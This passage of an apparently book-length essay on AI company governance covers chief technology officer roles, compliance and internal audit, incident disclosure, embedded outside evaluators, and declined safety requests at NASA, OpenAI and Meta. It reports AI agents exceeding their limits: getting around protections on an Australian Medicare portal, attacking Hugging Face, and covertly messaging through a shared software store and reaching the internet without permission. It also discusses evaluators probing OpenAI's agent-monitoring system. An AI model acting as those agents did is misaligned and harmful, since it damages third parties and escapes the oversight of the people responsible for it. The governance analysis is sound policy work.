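She acted well here. She did not take the chief executive's word for a legal exemption, and when the two accounts differed she chose the review. She kept the burden of proof on the person who wanted to skip the review, which Lund had failed to do. Her decision was also much easier than Lund's, since a review would normally take far less time than the wait for warmer weather that NASA feared.

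### Three days as interim chief executive

The four directors signed the document dismissing Altman and appointing Murati interim chief executive on 16 November 2023, the day before they told him. According to Toner's testimony, Murati did not want to stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was the person best able to do that, but said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her conversations with directors had contributed to the decision.

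Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked how talks with the board were going, she told him they were going very badly. She said the directors had explained all their reasons to her, and that she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help undo the decision. She was also the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

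OpenAI's former chief technology officer testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

The chief technology officer could consistently believe that the chief executive deceived his colleagues and that dismissing him overnight would destroy the company. Her text about the board's reasons is harder to reconcile with her demand for a fuller justification, though she may have found the reasons unconvincing or too vague to give to staff. Toner has an interest in blaming someone else for the failure of her own decision.

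The directors relied on Murati in two conflicting roles. Her evidence helped justify the dismissal, but as interim chief executive she had to retain employees who wanted Altman back. It would have been hard for her to tell them that her complaints had helped to remove him. Directors who intend to rely on a technology chief's evidence should find out beforehand whether she will repeat it in public, and should probably not also ask her to run the company.

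### Who made security decisions in 2026

Murati left OpenAI in 2024. In a later New York Times article, which DT Next reprinted, employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. The article also described security warnings that executives had put off before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

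Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on releases. A chief executive can reasonably delegate daily security decisions, but if the employees are right, Altman depends on Brockman and Stuckey to tell him when a security problem is serious enough to delay a release. Stuckey's job is to protect the company's systems. Brockman has to weigh security against his other responsibilities as president, so the conflict in the technology chief's role can continue under other job titles.

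### Three ways to design the role

A company could let the technology chief, who knows the product, can order a repair and can act in hours, decide whether to launch. Thiokol had something close to this power, because Hardy had said he would not launch over its objection. Lund and Kilminster could have stopped Challenger by repeating their initial recommendation not to launch, but that power made them the people NASA's managers had to persuade. This arrangement works better for minor precautions, such as Murati's decision to send GPT-4 Turbo for review. When a delay is expensive, the person responsible for the schedule should not make the final decision.

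Alternatively, the chief executive or a committee could decide after the technology chief gives a written opinion. The company should record this opinion before she discusses the launch date with anyone who wants to keep it. If she changes her mind, she should write down the new evidence that persuaded her. In the private discussion at Thiokol, the managers heard about tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of it. If Lund had been required to cite those tests as his reason, a reader could have asked whether anyone had run them in the cold.

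The opinion must also reach the people who make the final decision. Thiokol put both of its recommendations in writing, but the officials at the top of NASA's launch chain never saw the first. Murati also put her 2022 complaints in writing, but the document apparently went to the man she was complaining about, and it became public only through the trial. An AI company should therefore send the technology chief's opinion, and any later changes to it, to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time.

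Written opinions have drawbacks. Company lawyers may encourage vague language, because a clear warning could hurt the company in a lawsuit. A nervous technology chief might object to every launch to protect herself. Directors would eventually notice the habit, but they might miss a real warning before then.

A separate reporting line to the board would let the technology chief talk to directors without the chief executive in the room. This is the most useful design when her concern is the chief executive's honesty, as Murati's was. The meetings should follow a fixed schedule so that attending one doesn't look disloyal. The company could also require the board's consent before the chief executive dismisses her or cuts her pay. The main drawback is that she and the chief executive have to work together every day, and a chief executive who expects every disagreement to reach the directors may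 stop sharing doubts with her.

For expensive release decisions, a written opinion sent automatically to the board is probably the best of the three options, because it does not depend on the chief technology officer holding out through a long argument at night. Regular private meetings would also help with matters she cannot safely put in writing. The evidence for this comes largely from one space accident and one disputed episode at OpenAI, so it is far from conclusive.

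None of these designs helps much if the technology chief herself wants to launch. At Larkfield, she might believe that her engineers will finish the repair before anyone exploits the gap, and write that to the board. The directors would then need the safety team's own assessment, from someone who does not report to her.

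## Compliance officers, lawyers, risk officers and auditors

When the technology chief wants to launch a product, the board needs advice from people who don't have to deliver it. Large companies usually employ compliance officers, lawyers, risk officers and internal auditors, who can give that advice. Each is responsible for answering a different question, so a launch can pass one of their checks and fail another. The roles are easy to confuse because they all involve reviewing other people's work and can slow it down.

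### Four checks on the same launch

At Larkfield, the invented company, the monitoring system missed one simulated attack in five, and engineers needed six weeks to repair it. A compliance officer checks whether the company has met its rules. If Larkfield's rules had required only that a monitoring system be running on launch day, the compliance officer would have approved the launch.

The general counsel would consider the company's legal exposure, including who could sue and how the safety team's report would look in court. She might think the exposure is small if no statute sets a maximum miss rate. Her client is the company, not its chief executive, and American professional rules can require her to report a serious violation of the law to the board. Securities rules place a similar duty on lawyers who advise listed companies, which now include Anthropic. Neither duty applies to a launch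 that is dangerous but legal.

A risk officer asks how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Suppose Larkfield expects 40 serious attempts to misuse Lark 4 during the six weeks, and the model refuses 36 of them. The monitoring system has an 80% chance of catching each of the other four. The chance that it catches all four is about 41%, so even with an 80% detection rate, there is about a 59% chance that at least one attack gets through. The risk would be higher if users who found the gap told others about it.

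Internal audit, a unit independent of management that reports to the board, would check whether the one-in-five figure is reliable. If the testers ran only 25 simulated attacks and the system missed five, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%. The risk officer's 59% could then be as low as 25% or as high as 88%. An auditor would also ask who designed the attacks and whether the engineers had changed the system since the test.

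An activity can pass a compliance check and still be dangerous because people write rules for the dangers they know about. The Titanic sailed in 1912 with about 2,200 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178, which was more than British law required. The law set the number of boats by tonnage, and its top category began at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the Titanic's size. An activity can also break a rule without being dangerous. Microsoft skipped a required review when it ran an early test of GPT-4 in India, but the test probably endangered nobody.

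A risk officer also needs to know how much risk the company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies in their study scored below 25% on defining that level. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them. If a risk officer at such a company reported a 59% chance of a successful attack, nobody could say whether that was over the limit.

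### The three lines model

Companies often organise these jobs using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Schuett (2023) reports in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies use the model and that it is especially popular in finance. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line, which includes risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges the first line. Internal audit, the third line, stays out of daily operations and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee.

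Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that a board needs a risk officer to tell directors how large the risks are and a head of internal audit to tell them how far they can trust the risk officer's report.

Trading losses at the bank JPMorgan Chase show why someone has to check how risk is measured. In January 2012 the bank's investment office broke a limit on its value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. The bank then switched to a new model, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million overnight. That put the traders back within their limit, so someone who checked only the limit would have found nothing wrong. The traders went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a US Senate investigation. The bank's own inquiry found that staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that an error in one formula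 made the risk look smaller.

An AI company can make the same mistake if it changes a safety test shortly before a launch and compares the new score with the old threshold. The team that ran the test may have good reasons for the change, but someone outside the team should judge them too.

The model works badly when its lines aren't clearly separated. OpenAI's research and product teams build its AI systems, while its safety staff and Safety Advisory Group do much of the work of challenging those teams. The 2026 merger of safety with research made this separation even less clear, which makes an independent check more important.

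### What the McDonald's ruling asks of officers

A compliance chief may have a legal duty to pass on a warning even after the chief executive has rejected it. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. McDonald's stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself.

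Fairhurst argued that only directors owed the duty of oversight. Laster disagreed, partly because directors depend on officers for information, and partly because officers are the company's agents, who must tell it what it needs to know. Officers must try in good faith to set up a reporting system for the area they run, and must deal with any red flag they see there or report it upward. A finance chief's duty mainly covers finance, while a chief executive or compliance chief will probably have to watch the whole company. If a red flag is serious enough, an officer may have to report it even if it concerns another department.

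Suppose Larkfield's compliance chief tells the chief executive that the launch would break the law, and he refuses to delay it. The ruling doesn't set out every step she should take, but the board is the obvious place to go next because the chief executive's own decision is in question. Even if the directors read her warning and decide to go ahead, she has probably met her duty to report, though she still can't knowingly help the company break the law. If she drops the matter after the chief executive refuses, her memo could later be evidence that she knew the launch would be illegal.

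The ruling also makes the conversation with the chief executive easier. She can tell him she has to inform the directors, which sounds less disloyal than saying she has chosen to.

However, the ruling is a weak threat to officers who keep quiet. Stockholders face the same obstacles as when they sue directors, and an honest officer who writes a poor memo is not liable. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue him. The doubt about dangerous abilities that no law covers also applies to officers, and a head of safety who works several levels below the chief executive may not count as an officer.

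### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers should create internal audit units because developers have strong incentives to believe that their own safeguards work. Pausing development would be extremely expensive, so staff may comply with a safety framework only superficially. Auditors could check this by attending staff meetings, interviewing staff and reading their documents. They could also examine the safety tests, for example by asking which abilities nobody had tested or challenging researchers who explained away a bad result for their own model.

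The board would also get information that executives had not selected. Schuett cites Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal as a cautionary example, although he says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. Internal auditors could at least have checked Altman's claim about the GPT-4 approvals, so the board would not have had to rely on Helen Toner asking for the documents.

Schuett also argues that internal auditors could take reports from whistleblowers, though he acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit. An employee could tell an auditor about a dangerous model without taking confidential information outside the company, and the auditor could go to the board without asking a manager's permission.

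Schuett also describes drawbacks. Executives and researchers may find auditors annoying or fear what they will discover. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit that found flaws could have added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Schuett still thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, and he recommends outside reviewers to help protect auditors from capture by management.

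He argues mainly from experience in other industries. Studies there have linked internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has an established method for auditing an AI developer. Even so, internal audit would cost little to try by these companies' standards. Most had not publicly committed to it by late 2025, when seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on internal audit.

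In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for telling the board whether their methods of managing the gravest risks are adequate.

Internal audit would rarely help with an urgent request, because a proper audit takes weeks or months and Larkfield's head of safety had 12 days. But an audit the previous year could have found that Larkfield had no procedure for urgent requests, or that its reports to directors left out the advisory group's recommendations.

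### Who decides when to disclose an incident

Legal, compliance and security staff may also advise on when to tell outsiders about an incident. In 2026 OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, had got into a government website.

The agent was researching public medical spending on 18 June when it got around the protections on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal Medicare information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

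OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the attack on Hugging Face. Documents before the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

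Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before sending the agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Albanese told Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. Richard Marles, who met Altman earlier in September as acting prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned the matter.

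OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since early findings are often wrong. But Services Australia could have started protecting its portal before the investigation was finished if it had known which page the agent had used, when, and roughly how. If the weakness was still there in August, somebody else could have exploited it while OpenAI finished its account. European data protection law addresses this problem by giving companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator but letting them send the details later.

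The Australian government was slow too. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber security agency on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. A phone call to the right person might have saved much of that time.

OpenAI decided when to disclose the Hugging Face attack, but it isn't clear from the outside who at the company made that decision. Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey's reported role in daily security decisions does not establish that either of them made this one. Altman has said of the company's disclosures generally that "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, quote this remark in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) and argue that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

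Google confirmed in September 2026, after a press report, that it had had an incident in May. That gap was longer than the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, but the two periods measure different things. To judge Google fairly, an outsider would need to know when the company discovered the incident and when it told those affected. Its confirmation to the press doesn't establish either date, though it suggests that the press report determined when the public found out.

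A compliance officer might well have told OpenAI that California law did not require a report about Medicare. The state gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but its definition of such an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. The European code is broader and allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, though it is uncertain whether this would cover an Australian website. A risk officer, asked what could happen if OpenAI waited, would have had good reason to recommend calling the Australian government that day.

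A company can make such delays less likely by naming one person who must notify those affected within a few days of an incident's discovery. The board should regularly see a list of incidents with the dates of discovery and notification, and internal audit should check that the list is complete.

### Outside auditors

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called these commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

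The words "auditor or evaluator" give companies a lot of discretion, because the two do different jobs. An evaluator tests a model or a safeguard, while an auditor checks whether the company has followed a set of rules, as an accountant does with its financial statements. An evaluator might show that a model can attack computer networks without checking whether the chief executive followed the framework when approving its release.

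METR has been careful about this difference. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post on the Alignment Forum, says METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its recent work is much more thorough, but a company could still satisfy the accord by hiring an evaluator for one narrow task.

The board committee that the accord requires will gain little from an evaluator unless it hears from the evaluator directly.

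Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing an audit law for AI developers. A legal requirement is harder to abandon when the results are embarrassing. However, it does not by itself make an auditor independent. The energy company Enron was legally required to have its accounts audited, but in a single year before its collapse in 2001 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An AI auditor who hopes for more work from the same company would have a similar reason to be lenient.

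The European code requires independent outside evaluators to test models that may pose the gravest risks, with two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but companies could come to use it as an excuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

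### METR's work inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee. METR began such an assessment at Anthropic on 12 August 2026, a month before Dario Amodei and Sam Altman publicly promised this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

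Anthropic announced fuller terms in October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

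Excluding privileged information is understandable, since sharing legal advice with outsiders can make it available to the company's opponents in court. But evaluators may then not see a safety concern that staff discuss mainly with lawyers. A company that wants to be open with its evaluators should keep the technical facts in a separate document.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also plans three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has the highest level. A reader needs to know an evaluator's level before deciding how much a favourable report is worth, because the level affects what the evaluator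 can publish.

In its report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

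Earlier redactions had mattered much less. METR (2026) found five when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR thought that publishing those passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions.

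Much of the difference is probably due to the subject of the November report. Information about how Anthropic speeds up its research is commercially valuable, and it is also the best evidence of how quickly the risk is growing. The company withholds it partly for safety reasons, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

That is a good argument against publishing the report but a weaker one against showing it to someone in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company declined because the material was commercially sensitive. On 4 December he asked again, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's directors and trustees have an even stronger claim to read the redacted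 parts, since they can act on them.

Embedded evaluators can also compare what a company writes privately with what it publishes. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But METR was right that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

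### OpenAI's assessors

METR had a harder time at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from another nonprofit. The three investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

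The scope of that investigation caused disagreement inside the company. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed for reasons he disputes, said he had warned that METR would not get enough access. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in the Hindustan Times, reported both positions. Glaese's concern was legitimate, but it shows why the executive responsible for research should not decide what evaluators may see. A board committee could hear both sides and settle the question.

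METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, also each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently say where it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the repairs. An internal audit unit could do that, since it would still be at the company months later.

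OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has the clearest published terms. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

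OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it supports a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would make an employee's warning about a decision nobody wrote down very hard to publish.

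The other assignments are narrower. METR will examine how models misbehaved during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

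Critics compared these terms with the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

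OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and four outside teams are much better than none, but the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Employees learn of many problems through casual conversations and old messages, whereas an evaluator who must know whom to ask for is unlikely to find a concern that a manager has quietly put off.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz identified a larger gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Evaluators could therefore find a serious flaw in a model without learning whether executives knew about it when they launched the model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

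## Why urgent safety requests are declined

Safety staff who need something before a launch or a test usually ask for information, more time, or people and equipment. An extra photograph or test may take a few hours, while a delay may cost millions of dollars and a new team costs money every year. A reason that justifies refusing a delay therefore may not justify refusing a request for information.

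### Information: the pictures of Columbia that nobody took

On 17 January 2003, the day after the space shuttle Columbia launched, NASA's photo analysts noticed that foam had struck its left wing. The strike was bigger than any they had seen. None of their film showed the damage clearly, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced three separate requests for pictures:

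- On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran systems integration for the shuttle.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own department. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

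Under NASA's procedure, such a request should have gone through the engineers supporting the flight to the Mission Management Team, which Linda Ham chaired. An officer in mission control would then have contacted the military. None of the three requests took that route. Rocha's team sent its request through the engineering department, partly because mission managers had given the team so little guidance. Managers therefore saw the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

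By the morning of 22 January, Hale and Austin had both contacted the military without Ham's permission. When Austin told her, she tried to find out who wanted the pictures and whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. The managers she asked knew of none. She never asked Rocha's team, which was analysing the strike. At 8:30 am a NASA liaison officer cancelled the request, less than 90 minutes after Hale had made it.

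Ham's reasons were that turning the shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt the crew's experiments, that earlier pictures had not been very sharp, and that nobody could do anything about the damage anyway. But no one in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures were. The managers also did not look into a repair or a rescue during the flight. The accident board later had NASA study both.

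Rocha's team took the cancellation as the answer to its own request, although Ham had mainly been reacting to Hale's and Austin's calls. A contractor's manager had said that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators asked the team's members what that meant, most shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The burden of proof had shifted to them, as it had to engineers the night before Challenger's last launch.

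Rocha wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a printout to a colleague but did not send the email because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. On 29 January a senior NASA official accepted an offer of military pictures, but only as a low priority, and nobody had taken any when Columbia broke up three days later.

Ham knew that someone wanted satellite pictures. She told reporters that July that she had never received a formal request for them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). That may well be true, since all three requests went astray. The accident board concluded that managers asked who was requesting the photos when they should have asked whether the request had merit, and that they failed to hear the engineers partly because they did not ask or listen.

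According to Furniss, chairman Hal Gehman said before the board finished its report that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. Ham could have been right that the crew was beyond help. But she turned down pictures that would have taken a few hours away from experiments, because of two beliefs she could have checked.

### Delay: the warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported this exchange in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, based on messages seen by The New York Times. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures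 in response. In the full article, which DT Next reprinted, they also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that executives had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly.

The two employees wanted better monitoring. The executives apparently took this as a request to slow down, though it isn't clear that the employees asked for a delay. OpenAI might have paused only its hacking tests while engineers connected them to a monitor. An executive who treats every safety request as a threat to the launch date will refuse some that would take little time or effort.

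OpenAI says it takes all security concerns seriously and keeps developing its practices, but recognises "a need to move faster". The employees are anonymous, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's own investigation gives the warning some support. In late May an internal team saw AI agents using a shared software store as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

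The company wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. That qualification is fair, because when an agent probes a network during a hacking test, it can look as if the test is working, and the people on call may not have known what the other team had seen in May.

However, OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The two employees may have had a different kind of monitoring in mind. Even so, the company's own statement is good evidence that something close to what they asked for would have helped.

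OpenAI staff warned management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which relays an NDTV report based on five unnamed sources. Most of the company's code was in one large repository, and employees with access could read technical details of projects they did not work on. Some staff feared that a foreign government could access the repository fairly easily. Some who raised this concern concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about protecting the technology.

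OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the large store does not contain model weights. Matt Knight, then its head of security, had already said in 2024, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT", as quoted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both sides could be right, since a company can spend money on security for years and still have a weakness. Many start-ups also let engineers read each other's code because it speeds up their work.

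The evidence for these early warnings is thin. Nobody has published their wording, and the sources were guessing at management's motives. But if the account is accurate, the directors cannot blame a manager for keeping the concern from them.

### Resources: computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models.) OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

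*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never got anything close to 20%. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

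Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on how one interprets it. Spread evenly, 20% over four years is 5% a year, so 1–2% was far too little. But one of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure. OpenAI could have meant to provide 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. On that reading, the company was on schedule until it dissolved the team and could no longer give it the rest.

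A team of about 25 people might have had trouble using a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of chips held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources thought the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, because the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work.

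Lawsuits by American states describe a similar struggle over staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior executive, told the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in an email that the company's work on young users' well-being was "understaffed and fragmented", and asked for 45 employees, 20 of them engineers. According to court filings that the NZ Herald described, Zuckerberg did not reply. In November Clegg reduced his request to 32 people, none of them engineers. Susan Li, a finance executive, answered that she would defer to Zuckerberg and that funding looked unlikely.

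Business Insider (2023), citing a filing by Massachusetts, reported that Clegg was forwarding a plea from Instagram's well-being team. The concern therefore reached the person with authority to act on it, through one of his most senior colleagues.

Meta did not say whether it eventually approved the staff. It says the states rely on selective quotes and "cherry-picked documents", and that it has built more than 50 safety tools for young people. Meta was still disputing the states' case in August 2026, when it said they had no proof that anyone in their states had been misled, according to MLex (2026).

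Competition for good staff explains a refusal better than money alone. If each of the 45 employees had cost $500,000 a year, the total would have been $22.5 million, or about 0.02% of Meta's 2021 revenue of nearly $118 billion. In 2019, when another executive, David Ginsberg, asked for 24 people to study compulsive use and loneliness, Li told him within a week that the company would not fund the project because of staffing constraints.

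Ginsberg at least got a clear answer. Clegg waited about three months and then scaled back his proposal, although nobody had told him it was too big. Requests for resources, such as more safety staff, are especially easy to leave unanswered because they seldom have a deadline, whereas somebody has to decide on a request to delay a launch before the launch date.

### What the refusals have in common

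Several of these requests conflicted with a deadline that managers did not want to move. NASA planned to launch an important part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that day. The date was realistic when planners chose it in 2001, but by late 2002 NASA had no spare time left in the schedule, so any technical problem that delayed one flight would delay the rest.

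The launch schedule affected how managers thought about the foam. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham wrote to her boss that the argument for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike "was lousy then and still is". If the argument was wrong, NASA's rules would have required it to postpone the next flight, which she was due to help manage. Examining the wing closely could therefore have made NASA miss another launch date. Senior NASA managers denied that anyone had felt undue pressure to meet the date, but the accident board found that the evidence supported the employees who said they had.

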